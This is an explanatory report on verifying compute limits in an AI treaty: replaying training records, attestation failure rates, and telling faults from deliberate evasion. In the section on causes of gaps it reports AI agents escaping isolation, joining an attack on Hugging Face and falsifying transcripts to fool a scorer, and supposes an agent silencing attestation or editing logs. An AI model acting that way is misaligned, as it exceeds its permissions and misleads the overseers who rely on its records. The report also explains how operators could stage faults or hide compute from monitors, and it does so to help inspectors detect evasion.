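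They set the tolerance by running the same training on ten types of GPU, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD, and allowing three times the largest differences between honest runs. The method detected all four ordinary kinds of cheating they tried, including skipped data and lower-precision training. A contractor who knew the tolerance could stay inside it and pass, but changes small enough to pass did not alter the model's behavior in the way the contractor wanted. The same attack succeeded in at least one setting against the method of Jia and colleagues, and in at least one against that of Choi and colleagues. The largest model was Qwen3-4B, which has about four billion weights, and the checks added 14.3% to the computation. Exact replay, which forces every machine to round identically and so needs no tolerance, added nearly five times as much.

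OVIG covers only deviations that visibly change the gradients. It doesn't cover tampering with the optimizer state, the running averages that the training program keeps alongside the weights.

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) examined whether an inspector could skip replay and look for suspicious patterns in a run's statistics instead. Statistics exposed some kinds of heavy tampering, but when a fabricated run copied the statistics of a genuine one, none of the detectors tested rated it as more suspicious than honest runs, and only replay caught it. The models had between 100,000 and 500,000 weights. The full check took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining, mostly because the inspector trained a reference model for comparison, and it rejected up to 4.4% of honest runs.

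Two other approaches would not need the tolerance. In one, protected hardware signs a statement that an approved program turned particular data into a particular model. The statement is reliable only if the hardware is secure, and the operator can attack the processors it owns. The other is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a program ran correctly without revealing anything about the data. It would suit rival states because neither would have to trust the other's chips or disclose its model.

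The obstacle is speed. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per training step for a model with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a step for a model with 100 billion would take almost three hours on the same equipment, and 100,000 steps would take about 30 years. More equipment or better methods could shorten this, but the system is far from practical for runs of that size.

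| Work | Largest model tested | Cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | About 24 million weights | Retraining of the segments checked | Forgery costs more than training, which later attacks disproved |
| Choi and colleagues | 1 billion weights | 1.3% of training, plus any replay | The operator fixes its data before training |
| Liu and Sharma | 2.02 billion weights | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | The trainer can't alter the signing program |
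| Su and colleagues | About 4 billion weights | 14.3% more computation | Most of the committee is honest |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 500,000 weights | 1.5 to 2.3 times one retraining | The inspector is honest, and the selection stays secret until the operator commits |
| Zero-knowledge system cited by Liu and Sharma | 10 million weights | Just under a second per step | The mathematics is sound |

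All of these tests used far less computation than the runs that a treaty would limit. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of text, so the GPT-2 run, with 8.8 billion tokens, took about 6.5 × 10^18 operations. The limit in the first sample rule is about 1.5 million times higher. Nobody has published forgery tests on a run of that size, and an adjudicator should not assume that error rates from small models apply to it.

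### How many segments the inspector has to repeat

If a share *p* of the segments in a training record is false, *n* random checks catch at least one false segment with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, the same formula as for samples of network traffic.

The inspector can also use the formula in reverse. If 1% of the segments were false, 300 checks would all come back clean only 4.9% of the time. An inspector who finds nothing wrong in 300 checks can therefore say with 95% confidence that less than about 1% of the segments are false. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of checks, so 3,000 clean checks lower it to about 0.1%.

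The significance of these percentages depends on how much work was declared. The 50,000-chip data center in the earlier compute accounting example declared 4.9 × 10^25 operations in a month. The table shows how much of that total could still be false after a clean result.

| Checks without a failure | Largest false share at 95% confidence | Declared operations that could be false |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 1.3 × 10^25 |
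| 50 | 5.8% | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 4.9 × 10^23 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 4.9 × 10^22 |

Ten clean checks can't rule out a whole forbidden run. Fifty can, because the false work they could miss, plus the 2.8 × 10^24 operations that the accounting left unexplained, would come to at most about 57% of the limit. Thousands of checks would be excessive for this rule in a single month, but an inspector covering a whole year would need more than fifty.

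The calculation assumes that the inspector chooses segments at random and that the operator can't predict the choice. The operator has to commit to the complete record before the selection, and the random numbers should come from a source that neither side controls. Nguyen and colleagues suggest using the hash of the next block in a public ledger. An independent source also protects the inspector from the charge of picking segments to embarrass the operator. If segments differ in size, the inspector has to make each one's chance of selection proportional to the work it contains, or an operator could hide a large false segment among thousands of tiny honest ones.

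The calculation also assumes that a check never passes a false segment. If each check catches a false segment only half the time, the inspector needs twice as many checks, and 300 clean results support a limit of 2% instead of 1%. More checks do not help if the test has a systematic weakness. The forgery that Fang and colleagues hid inside the fixed tolerance would have passed 3,000 checks as well as 300. The percentages therefore measure only the risk that the inspector checked the wrong segments, and an adjudicator has to ask separately whether the test can recognize a forgery in a segment it does check.

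Random sampling is also likely to miss a single small change. Hiding a backdoor, a secret trigger for bad behavior, may require altering only one or two segments out of thousands. Checks aimed at unusually large changes, like those of Jia and colleagues, help find a splice in the record. Sampling is better at enforcing a rule about the total size of a run, because hiding a violation would require falsifying many segments.

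Su and colleagues found that up to 0.43% of honest steps also failed when they set the tolerance at the largest differences seen in calibration. At that rate, 73% of honest operators would fail at least one of 300 checks. Su and colleagues then tripled the tolerance, which reduces such failures but makes forgery easier. A better response is to repeat a failed segment on several types of machine before treating the failure as evidence, because a false segment should fail on all of them.

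The computation needed for 300 checks depends on segment length. The GPT-2 record had only 18 segments, so 300 random checks would have repeated the whole run many times over. For 300 checks to repeat only 1% of a run, the run would need 30,000 segments. At one terabyte per checkpoint, storing all the checkpoints would take 30 petabytes. Choi and colleagues suggest that the operator could save fewer checkpoints. When the inspector selects a segment, the operator would repeat it on its own chips, saving checkpoints at shorter intervals, and the inspector would then repeat only a small piece of it. This would reduce storage and leave most of the repeated work to the operator.

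The inspector also needs suitable chips and access to the data, which the operator will want to keep secret. Shavit proposes that the operator bring the files to a small cluster that both sides trust and that is cut off from all networks. Only the result would leave the cluster. This is much like the sealed room for tapped traffic.

### What replay can't rule out

When a record passes a well-designed replay, it is good evidence that the recorded process, data and settings produce the model in question. The inspector can then use the record to check how many operations the run took, how much of it was reinforcement learning, and whether the data include forbidden material. If the operator says that a declared model took 6 × 10^24 operations and the inspector suspects 2 × 10^25, replay is the right test.

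A successful replay doesn't show when the computation took place or which chips did it. Some developers publish their checkpoints together with the exact order of their training data, as EleutherAI did for the models that Choi and colleagues used. An operator could present such a record as its own, and every replay would succeed because the record is genuine. To prevent this, the inspector could supply a random number at the start of each declared run, which the operator would have to mix into the starting weights. Any record made earlier would then have the wrong starting weights. If the operator also sent the inspector hashes every week during the run, the inspector could check that the run advanced at a plausible speed.

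A pass also does not show that the operator trained nothing else. Shavit notes that if companies voluntarily published hashed records, the records would not prove that the companies had no undisclosed models. A secret run has no record to test, so replay can help rule one out only by showing that the declared work is real and leaves too few chip-hours for anything else.

The operator of the silent chips could make that argument. Suppose it presents a declared run of 6 × 10^24 operations, and 300 random segments pass. At least 99% of the run is probably genuine. If the silent chips did that run, it took up more than a third of their capacity in those weeks, which left too little for a complete forbidden run. But if the operator did the declared training on other chips, or in January, the record would still pass and the silent chips would have been free for the whole period. The defense therefore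 depends more on the hashes that the inspector received in March, and on any evidence of which machines held the data, than on the 300 successful replays.

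## How often honest chips fail to attest

The inspector received no attestations from 12,000 chips in March. How much this counts against the operator depends on the base rate, which is how often the same thing happens to operators who follow the rules. An honest operator can cause a gap, where an expected attestation never arrives, or an anomaly, where one arrives but doesn't match what the inspector expected.

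### Innocent causes

Some chips stop attesting because they break. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month in its AI clusters, and many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. If those rates apply to whole servers, an operator with 12,000 chips in 1,500 servers would lose 30 to 75 servers a month. A replacement chip has its own key, so it can't close the gap in the old chip's attestations, and it isn't on the inspector's list until the operator registers it.

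A repair can also make a healthy chip fail the check. On some GPUs of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, Nvidia permanently turns off faulty memory channels so that customers can keep using the chip. This changes the measurements in the chip's attestation, and several older driver versions don't recognize the change. A repaired chip running one of them fails until the operator installs a newer driver. Nvidia says these failures are not a security vulnerability, but an inspector sees only that the measurements don't match. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists wrong settings, altered software and harmful activity as possible causes of such a mismatch.

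The check also fails if Nvidia's service has no reference value for the installed driver or start-up firmware, which could happen if an operator installs an update too early. *PRA-TLS* (2026) describes experiments in which Ruffin and colleagues found that unexpected operating-system updates made honest machines fail attestation in Keylime, an open-source system.

The operator of the silent chips blames a faulty update, which has a partial precedent. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns that firmware version 1.6.0 for Hopper servers might make a GPU disappear from its server during start-up in one of the protected modes. Version 1.7.0 fixed this. Nvidia doesn't support downgrading from version 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier, so an operator with a bad update may have to wait for the next one. This restriction makes a gap of several weeks more believable, although Nvidia doesn't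 say how many GPUs the fault affected.

An expired or revoked certificate can make many chips fail attestation at once. In Intel's sample result, both GPUs rely on the same reference-value certificates, which expire on 17 October and 8 December 2027. If Nvidia renewed them late, every chip with the affected driver or firmware could start failing on the same day. Revocation has a similar effect, because Nvidia treats a driver or firmware version as unusable once it revokes that version's certificate.

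Outages and policy changes at the manufacturer can cause gaps too. Nvidia's status page lists problems with its cloud platform lasting about two hours and forty minutes on 10 June 2025, but not whether they affected attestation. Nvidia's service agreement excludes interruptions shorter than 15 minutes from its availability figures, so they could understate the number of failed checks. In August 2025 Nvidia planned to start limiting requests from customers without an access key, and an operator who missed the notice could have had many checks fail from then on. An inspector who collects raw reports avoids most of these gaps.

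A data center with no internet connection can't fetch reference values or revocation status, although Nvidia offers such sites a local store of both (Nvidia, *Customer-Managed Attestation*). *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial network that ties each protected virtual machine to the internet address from which it first attested. If the address changes for any reason, the machine becomes permanently inaccessible and its owner has to request a new one.

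Computing errors are a much smaller cause. If radiation caused 30 errors per billion chip-hours, 100,000 chips would have fewer than one error every ten days. Defective chips make far more errors. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) reports a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking in AI chips with known defects, or about one per chip every 45 days of checking. Few of these errors would spoil an attestation, because chips spend very little time signing. If one does, a second attempt will usually pass. Such errors can't explain why thousands of chips would fail to attest for five weeks.

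### What large clusters report

The best-known failure count comes from Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The training job ran on 16,384 GPUs and stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. Meta attributed about 78% of these interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Maintenance and other planned changes, including firmware upgrades, stopped the job another 47 times. At the same rate per GPU, a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop unexpectedly about 47 times a day.

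Newer figures vary widely. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports two rates from Meta, one for a cluster of about 32,000 GPUs and a much higher one for 100,000. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives figures for ByteRobust, a system that manages training on 9,600 GPUs. The last column of the table scales each rate to a fleet of 100,000 chips.

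| Fleet | Reported rate | Events per day on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 16,384 GPUs | 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days | 47 |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day | 29, with eight GPUs per server |
| Meta, 100,000 GPUs | One failure every 18 minutes | 80 |
| ByteRobust, 9,600 GPUs | 38,236 explicit failures in three months | About 4,400 |

The highest figure is about 150 times the lowest, mostly because the studies counted different things. ByteRobust detected hundreds of failures a day but still kept training productive 97% of the time, so most of those failures can't have caused a long stop. The two newer Meta rates show that scaling up a rate from a smaller cluster can give an estimate that is wrong by a factor of almost three.

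Job interruptions are only a proxy for missing attestations. One failed chip can stop a job running on 100,000 chips, even though the other 99,999 can still attest. About a fifth of the interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues classified on 32,000 GPUs were communication timeouts, software bugs or numerical errors, and the chips could probably still have signed a report afterwards. But an expired certificate can make every chip fail attestation without interrupting any job.

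The counts also leave out how long a chip stays silent. Meta can restart a job in about ten minutes by using spare GPUs, but the broken server may wait days for repair. The average number of silent chips is the number of failures per day, times the chips lost in each failure, times the days until they return. At Meta's 2024 rate, a data center with 40,000 chips would have about 19 failures a day. If each failure took one eight-GPU server out of service for two and a half days, about 380 chips, or 1%, would be silent on a typical day. The loss of one server per failure and the repair time are both assumptions.

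### Setting an alarm level

Suppose the inspector accepts 1% as the daily rate at which honest chips fail to attest. The data center has 40,000 chips in 5,000 servers, and the inspector counts servers because a broken server stops all eight of its chips from attesting. On an average day, 50 servers will fail to attest. If servers fail independently, the standard deviation is the square root of 5,000 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 7. Most days will have between 43 and 57 server failures, so the inspector should set the alarm threshold well above 57.

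The table shows how often an honest operator would exceed three possible alarm levels. The last column assumes the honest rate is really 1.5%.

| Alarm when more than this many servers are silent | False-alarm days per year at 1% | False-alarm days per year at 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 26 | About 350 |
| 70 | 1 | About 250 |
| 80 | About one day in 90 years | About 95 |

An alarm set at 70, which seems reasonable at the assumed rate, would go off on two days out of three if that rate were off by half a percentage point. The inspector would soon ignore the alarm, or would accuse an operator whose repair team was just slow.

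A higher level also lets a dishonest operator hide more work. An operator who knew the level could silence just enough extra servers each day to stay at 70, an average of 20 servers, or 160 chips. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second each, those chips could perform about 2 × 10^24 operations in a year, a fifth of the limit in the first sample rule. With the level at 80, the hidden work could reach three tenths of the limit. Any rule that excuses a fixed number of missing reports has the same trade-off.

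### Failures that happen together

These calculations work only when servers fail independently. *MCCL* (2026) cites a similar estimate for network links. If each link lasts five years on average, a cluster with 100,000 of them will lose the first in less than half an hour.

If each of 1,500 servers had an independent 1% chance of failing to attest on a given day, the chance that all of them would fail that day would be 1 in 10^3000. An inspector could present this number as proof of guilt, but it shows only that the failures had a common cause, which may be innocent.

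A model of failures with shared causes needs to count events at a data center instead of silent chips. On most days about 50 servers are silent, but on a few days hundreds or thousands are. Raising the alarm level from 70 to 80 servers removes almost all the false alarms from separate failures but none of those from shared causes, because a bad update that silences 1,500 servers exceeds both levels. If a data center has two such events a year, the inspector will have at least two false alarms a year at either level. The relevant base rate for silent chips is therefore how often an honest data center has a shared failure of that size and length, and the failure rate of a single chip is almost no help in estimating it.

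Failures can also cluster in a few bad machines. *AIReSim* (2026) cites earlier work in which a small share of servers caused most of the systematic failures. At Meta, 37 interruptions from numerical errors came from seven servers, according to Salpekar and colleagues. A server that fails every week may therefore have faulty hardware, though it would look suspicious under a model that assumes every server fails at the same rate.

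The largest measurement of hardware-held keys shows the same clustering across whole product lines. *DROIDCCT* (Moghimi, Mihai et al., 2026) tested cryptographic operations on about 600 million Android devices. About 0.04% of attempts to sign with ECDSA, a common signature method, failed. Excluding groups of devices with unusually high error rates lowered the figure to 0.0002%. If 40,000 chips each signed once a day, the first rate would mean 16 failures a day and the second about one every 12 days. The devices were mostly phones, and data center GPUs may behave differently. The result still suggests that an industry-wide average may not apply to one operator, whose chips may all be the same model with the same bug.

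### The missing figures

Nobody has published how often honest AI chips fail attestation across a large fleet, how long the failures last, or how often thousands of chips fail together. For training records, Nguyen and colleagues have measured how often their check rejects honest runs. The inspector's procedure affects that rate. When they matched the inspector's reference training to the operator's by passes through the data instead of by number of steps, the share of honest runs rejected rose from zero to 8.9% for one type of model.

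Some companies probably already have data on how often honest chips fail to attest. Patidar and colleagues describe a network that repeats its attestation about every 72 minutes and takes a machine offline after any failed check. Its operators could count the failures, but the paper gives no rate. Nvidia designed its fleet-monitoring software to collect errors and configuration data from customers' GPUs. A large study of attestation failures is feasible, because researchers have already analyzed ordinary failures across 150 million GPU-hours, according to *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (2026).

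Without such data, the adjudicator has no measurement showing whether the likelihood ratio for the March gap is closer to 90 or 3.

A pilot could measure how often honest chips fail to attest. Baker and colleagues say every technical layer of checking needs pilot programs, and suggest voluntary commitments by companies or work with government AI safety institutes. The inspector would challenge the chips at cooperating data centers every day, using the same procedure as the planned agreement, and would record the length, size and eventual explanation of every gap. The rate of independent failures would become clear within weeks, because at a 1% rate, 10,000 chips would miss about 3,000 reports in a month.

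Shared failures would take much longer to measure, because each data center counts as one observation however many chips it has. If 100 data centers took part for three years and none had a gap like the one in March, the inspector could say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1% per data center per year. A single data center with 100,000 chips would need 300 years to support the same claim. The 100 data centers would count for less if they all depended on the same firmware or the same Nvidia service.

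The volunteers would probably be well-run companies, so their failure rate might be lower than that of an operator with older equipment. A participant might also want a high published rate, since that would make its own future gaps less suspicious. The inspector should therefore ask participants for repair records and check a sample of the reported failures on site.

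## Telling a fault from deliberate evasion

A count of honest failures would show the adjudicator how often a gap like the one in March happens to operators who follow the rules, but not what caused the March gap. The 2026 working draft that proposed network taps calls this the attribution problem. A hash mismatch alone doesn't show whether the operator cheated, radiation flipped a bit or the checking software mishandled an unusual case.

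According to the draft, confusing faults with deliberate evasion can ruin an agreement in two ways. If operators learn that the inspector will accept any anomaly as a malfunction, cheating becomes safer. If the inspector treats every bug as a violation, false accusations will soon end the agreement. The draft therefore calls for testing before use, to learn which false alarms are typical, and for an agreed series of disclosures that ends in a finding of either error or malice, but it does not specify what those disclosures should be.

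### Four possible causes

An adjudicator should consider four explanations for a gap or an anomaly:

- Something broke in the chip, the network, the manufacturer's service or the inspector's own software.
- The operator evaded the check, for example by switching reporting off during a secret run.
- Someone else interfered, such as a foreign intelligence service, a criminal group or an employee acting behind the management's back.
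- An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by itself, changed something that nobody had told it to change.

Interference matters most between hostile states. The inspector may work for a government that wants the operator found guilty, and that government may be able to hack the operator's reporting system.

The last explanation would have sounded far-fetched until recently. In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR examined the agents' records, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The falsified entries the investigators noticed were small tests. The agents were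 trying to fool a program they thought would score their work, and showed no sign of trying to fool people.

That incident involved hacking, not training. Still, an agent with administrator access to a data center could plausibly stop attestation reports or edit a log. Such an agent is a much less plausible explanation for a large secret training run, because the operator's staff would have had to overlook thousands of busy chips for weeks.

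### The tests, cheapest first

The inspector can start with tests that take minutes and move on to more demanding ones only if the answer is still unclear. The effort estimates in the table are rough judgments.

| Test | Likely effort | What it helps to separate |
|---|---|---|
| Send a new challenge | Minutes | A passing fault from a lasting cause |
| Check the dates of error codes and repair orders | Days | A real fault from an excuse invented later |
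| Look for clusters by hall, time and owner | Days | Many separate breakdowns from one shared cause |
| Read the power meters | Days, if the meters were already there | Chips that stopped working from chips that only stopped reporting |
| Add up the missing chip-time | Days | Gaps that could hide a forbidden run from gaps that couldn't |
| Examine removed chips in a laboratory | Weeks | Broken hardware from healthy or altered hardware |
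| Open the committed logs and replay samples | Weeks | Declared work from other work |

Issuing a new challenge resolves temporary faults such as a stray bit flip. A successful retry clears an operator whose chips stopped responding for ten minutes, but not one whose chips stopped responding for five weeks, because a secret training run could have finished in that time.

If an operator blames a faulty update when its chips stop reporting, the inspector can test that explanation fairly easily by loading the same update onto a server of the same type. The manufacturer can also say whether other customers' chips stopped reporting. If the update works everywhere else, the operator has to explain what was different about its machines.

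Document dates help because a real fault usually leaves records, such as error codes, a support request or an order for spare parts, before anyone asks about it. Records that only the operator holds are easy to backdate, so the inspector should look for copies elsewhere. In the March case, the best document would be the manufacturer's copy of the support request. A date of 3 March would fit the operator's account, while a date one day after the inspector's first letter would suggest that the operator either didn't care about the failure or needed an excuse. Login records can support or undermine a claim that an intruder was responsible.

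If the operator blames an AI agent, the inspector needs the instructions that the agent received and a record of what it did, preferably one that the agent could not access. Examining these takes longer than checking a repair order. METR's team worked on OpenAI's premises for six days and used about $400,000 worth of AI to analyze over a thousand transcripts. A full inquiry into such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. An operator could also order an agent to stop the reports and then claim that the agent acted alone, so the instructions matter more than the agent's actions.

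The clustering test compares the number of failures in a short period with the normal failure rate. At the rate Meta reported in 2024, a fleet of 100,000 chips would have about 47 unexpected failures a day, or two an hour. Suppose 600 chips in one hall stop reporting within an hour. Even if each failure took out a whole eight-chip server, that would be 75 failures in an hour, when about two are expected. If failures were independent, the chance of this would be about 1 in 10^88. The inspector can therefore rule out independent failures, but not a shared cause such as a broken network switch, a bad update, an intruder or an order from management.

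To find the shared cause, the inspector has to compare the chips that stopped reporting with the wiring plan, the update schedule and the customer list. Suppose the hall has four switches with 600 chips behind each. If all 600 chips behind one switch stopped reporting, and no others did, a switch failure is a good explanation. If 150 chips behind each switch stopped reporting, a switch failure is not a good explanation. If those chips also belonged to a single project, somebody probably chose them.

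The test needs frequent reports. If chips reported once a day at staggered times, those cut off by a failed switch would miss their reports at different points over the next 24 hours, and the sudden failure would look gradual.

### What power readings can settle

Before showing the operator any power readings, the inspector should ask it to state in writing whether the chips were idle or busy, so that it can't adjust its answer to match them.

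Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much computation an operator could hide from a perfect power meter. They used an Nvidia A100 GPU, which drew between 63 and 96 watts when idle, depending mostly on how recently it had been working. With a margin for measurement error, the range is 60 to 101 watts. An operator who claimed a chip was idle could keep its idle draw at the bottom of that range and use the other 41 watts for hidden work.

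At the energy use per operation that Kimpson and colleagues measured, those 41 watts could run the chip at about 5% of its peak capacity if the hidden work consisted of real language-model layers. They could run it at about 26% if the work consisted of multiplications by zero, which use the least energy but compute nothing useful. If the 12,000 silent chips behaved like the A100 and each had a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, 5% of capacity would come to about 1.9 × 10^24 operations in 35 days, a fifth of the limit in the first sample rule. Readings that fit idle chips would therefore be strong evidence that nobody used them for a forbidden run, whoever stopped the reports.

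The meter is far less useful if the operator says the chips were busy with declared work, because high readings fit all four explanations. The operator can also run the declared work on data that takes less energy to process and use the saved energy for other work. Kimpson and colleagues built pairs of runs that used the same total energy, where one run did only the declared work and the other also did hidden work. The hidden work took up to 41% of the machine's capacity. In the theoretical worst case it could reach 116% of capacity, because it might use a faster number format than the declared work.

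In the best case that Kimpson and colleagues considered, the hidden share fell to 5.9% for an inspector with more information. But the inspector would have to rerun the declared work, assume that the hidden work resembled the language-model layers the researchers tested, and know the chips' clock speed, which no inspector can yet observe reliably. Kimpson and colleagues measured single chips using the chips' own energy counters, and they expect the uncertainty to be larger with a separate meter on the power cable.

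### Whether the gap was big enough to matter

The inspector can quickly calculate whether silent chips could have completed a forbidden run, but first needs to know which chips were silent, for how long and whether power readings show that any were idle. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second each, the 12,000 chips could have completed a forbidden run of 10^25 operations in the five weeks they were silent. The 600 chips in one hall would need about sixteen months. If those 600 were silent for a day, the inspector can treat the gap as a maintenance problem even without learning the cause.

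The inspector should keep a running total of the gaps, because an operator might spread a forbidden run over many short ones. 482 one-day gaps on 600 chips would be enough.

### Broken chips and unopened logs

If the operator says that hardware failed, the inspector can ask for the failed parts. A laboratory can check whether they are broken in the way the operator described, and may find signs that someone opened or altered them. It often cannot tell when the damage happened, so an operator could break a working chip after the inspector asked to see it.

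If a chip works in the laboratory, the claimed fault may still have been real, because many defects cause errors only now and then. The median defective AI chip produces one wrong output every 45 days of checking. At that rate, a one-day test would have about a 2% chance of catching the defect, and a week-long test about 14%.

The most demanding test is to open the logs and replay a sample of the work, which is possible if the operator sent the inspector hashes during the gap. A sample that passes leaves less chip-time that could have gone to a secret run. If the data doesn't match the hashes, somebody changed or lost it after the operator sent them, but the inspector can't tell who from the mismatch alone.

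A mismatch in the recomputed results is harder to interpret, because a cheat can blame it on rounding and other noise. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), a working draft, concludes that an inspector who knows a short list of factors can reproduce the results of modern software for running finished models down to the last bit. It reports that only one of these factors changes during normal operation. This is the batch size, the number of requests that a chip processes together, so the operator can log it as a single number. Baker and colleagues list six causes of variation and a remedy for each, such as recording the starting values of random number generators.

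An agreement could require operators to record the factors that cause noise in replays. Operators could then no longer blame noise for a mismatch, and a mismatch that appeared on several machines would have to come from a false record or a flaw in the checking software. For now this works best for models answering users' requests, since replays of training usually still need a tolerance for small differences.

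### Fishing vessels that stop transmitting

Researchers have already tried to tell faults from deliberate evasion on a large scale in ship tracking. Many ships carry a transponder that broadcasts their identity and position through the automatic identification system (AIS), which exists to prevent collisions. Satellites pick up the signals, so the public can follow fishing fleets, and some crews switch the transponder off. But signals also disappear because of interference in crowded waters or because too few satellites are overhead.

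Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, started with 3.7 billion messages sent by fishing vessels between 2017 and 2019. To exclude gaps in these messages that they couldn't classify, they considered only those that lasted at least 12 hours, began more than 50 nautical miles from shore, and fell in an area where satellites normally received more than ten positions a day from each vessel. They counted a gap as deliberate only if satellites had received at least 14 positions from the vessel in the 12 hours before it. A vessel with a strong signal right up to the gap had probably not sailed into an area of poor reception.

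This rule flagged 55,368 gaps. In Welch and colleagues' tests on cases with known answers, it wrongly flagged 3.7% of the innocent gaps, and 86% of the gaps it flagged were deliberate. They had tuned it to avoid false accusations, and their overall accuracy score implies that it missed about half of the deliberate gaps.

The 86% would not carry over to a data center, because it depends on deliberate gaps being common. They made up roughly a third of the test cases. If only one gap in a hundred were deliberate, the same rule would be right about 11% of the time when it called a gap deliberate. An inspector who borrowed the method would also need to measure how often chips fail when no one is evading the rules, just as Welch and colleagues mapped satellite reception.

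Some of their other findings apply more easily to chips. Transponder gaps were more common where a crew had something to gain, such as just outside other countries' fishing zones and near the refrigerated cargo ships that collect catches at sea. The crew of the Oyang 77 switched off its transponder nine times near Argentina's zone before the coast guard caught the ship and charged it with illegal fishing. An inspector could similarly check whether an operator's gaps tend to begin when a large block of its chips has just become free.

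An independent signal can reveal what happened during a gap in a record. One fishing crew turned off its vessel's transponder but left another running on its fishing gear, and that signal showed the vessel meeting a cargo ship to hand over its catch. Both ships had permission for the transfer. Power meters and network taps could provide a similar signal in a data center.

Many fishing crews also stop broadcasting their position for lawful reasons. Welch and colleagues found that tuna vessels tended to do this near pirates, and that trawlers off Alaska probably did it to hide good fishing grounds from competitors. US authorities could still follow the trawlers through a separate system that crews may not legally switch off. An operator of AI chips might likewise stop reporting to protect a customer's secrets or to contain a cyberattack. That would be deliberate and might break the duty to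 report, but it would not be evidence of secret training.

### Broken seals and missing cameras

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with ambiguous failures for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) seals equipment and containers and installs cameras to tell whether anyone has moved nuclear material between visits. When a seal or camera fails, inspectors usually can't tell why from the device itself. Baker and colleagues note that a common response is to measure the whole stock of material again, which is slow and expensive.

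By July 2010, the operator of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz had broken seals on several occasions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wrote to Iran about this on 19 July, and Iran replied on 9 August that the breakages were accidental, according to a September report by the IAEA (2010). The inspectors needed a full inventory check to find out whether any material or equipment was missing, and they had scheduled it for October, Space Daily reported.

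The IAEA (2011) reported the results the following February. By 17 October 2010 the plant had taken in 34,737 kilograms of natural uranium hexafluoride, the gas used for enrichment, and produced 3,135 kilograms of low-enriched gas. Both figures matched Iran's declarations. The remaining 31,600 kilograms or so should have been in the leftover depleted gas and inside the equipment. The agency was still evaluating that balance more than four months after the count.

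The inventory check couldn't show whether the seals had broken by accident, but inspectors could still weigh the uranium to find out whether any was missing, which was the question that mattered. An inspector can use the same method for the second sample rule. If a camera in a data center fails, the inspector can count the chips and challenge each one to prove its identity. This method doesn't work for the first sample rule, because the computing time a chip spent in March leaves nothing to measure in April. The inspector can measure that time only with readings taken in March, such as power records or the hashes from network taps.

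Sometimes nobody can recover those readings, as happened in Iran in 2021. In June an attack that Iran blamed on Israel damaged a workshop at Karaj that made parts for uranium-enrichment centrifuges. Iran removed the IAEA's four cameras from the workshop and let inspectors see them on 4 September. One was in pieces, one had severe damage and two looked intact, according to Bloomberg (2021). The destroyed camera's recording unit and data storage were missing from the debris, and the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, wrote that the agency could not recover its knowledge of what the cameras had covered.

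An unnamed Iranian official said the attack had also destroyed the storage device (Tasnim, *Official Rejects IAEA's Account of Camera Memory at Iran's Nuclear Site*). When a reporter asked Grossi in December whether the device could have vanished in the attack, he replied, "We have doubts about that" (Khera, 2021, *UN nuclear chief casts 'doubt' on missing Iran data*). Both sides could be partly right, since an outsider may have broken the camera and Iran may then have taken the chance to withhold the recording. An adjudicator should therefore ask separately who caused a gap in the record and who took advantage of it.

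Iran's conduct after the attack was also evidence. In early September the agency still hadn't been able to install replacement cameras, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Raises Serious Concerns About Monitoring*. The two sides agreed on replacements only in mid-December. An honest operator usually wants monitoring back quickly, because every day without it adds to suspicion. Iran may have had other reasons to delay, such as gaining bargaining power in nuclear talks. In the March dispute, the adjudicator should ask whether the operator invited inspectors into the hall during those five weeks or offered them another way to check the chips.

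### Faults staged to look ordinary

A careful violator could make evasion look like a fault by installing an update that it knew would break reporting, or by disabling a switch that served exactly the chips it wanted to use. The error codes would be genuine, the support request would have the right date, and the chips that stopped reporting would match the wiring plan, so the first three tests would probably find nothing wrong. According to the working draft, an attacker can also rehearse in secret on a copy of the monitoring system until the trick works reliably.

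The power and chip-time tests are harder to evade because they don't depend on why the reports stopped. A staged fault helps a violator only if the chips keep working, and working chips use electricity. To explain the electricity use, the violator would have to claim that the chips were doing declared work, and would then need a training record for that work that passes when replayed.

A violator also needs the fault to last as long as the training run. With 12,000 chips at the assumed speed, a run of 10^25 operations takes about 24 days. The inspector can ask the manufacturer how long other customers took to fix the same problem. If most of them finished in two days, the operator has to explain why its repair took more than three weeks. Splitting the run across many short gaps avoids one long repair but produces hundreds of incidents.

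If the operator claims that hundreds of chips failed, the inspector should choose which ones go to the laboratory. An operator that picks the samples can send only broken chips and hide the working ones. If only half of 600 reportedly failed chips are broken and the inspector picks ten at random, the chance that all ten are broken is about 1 in 1,000.

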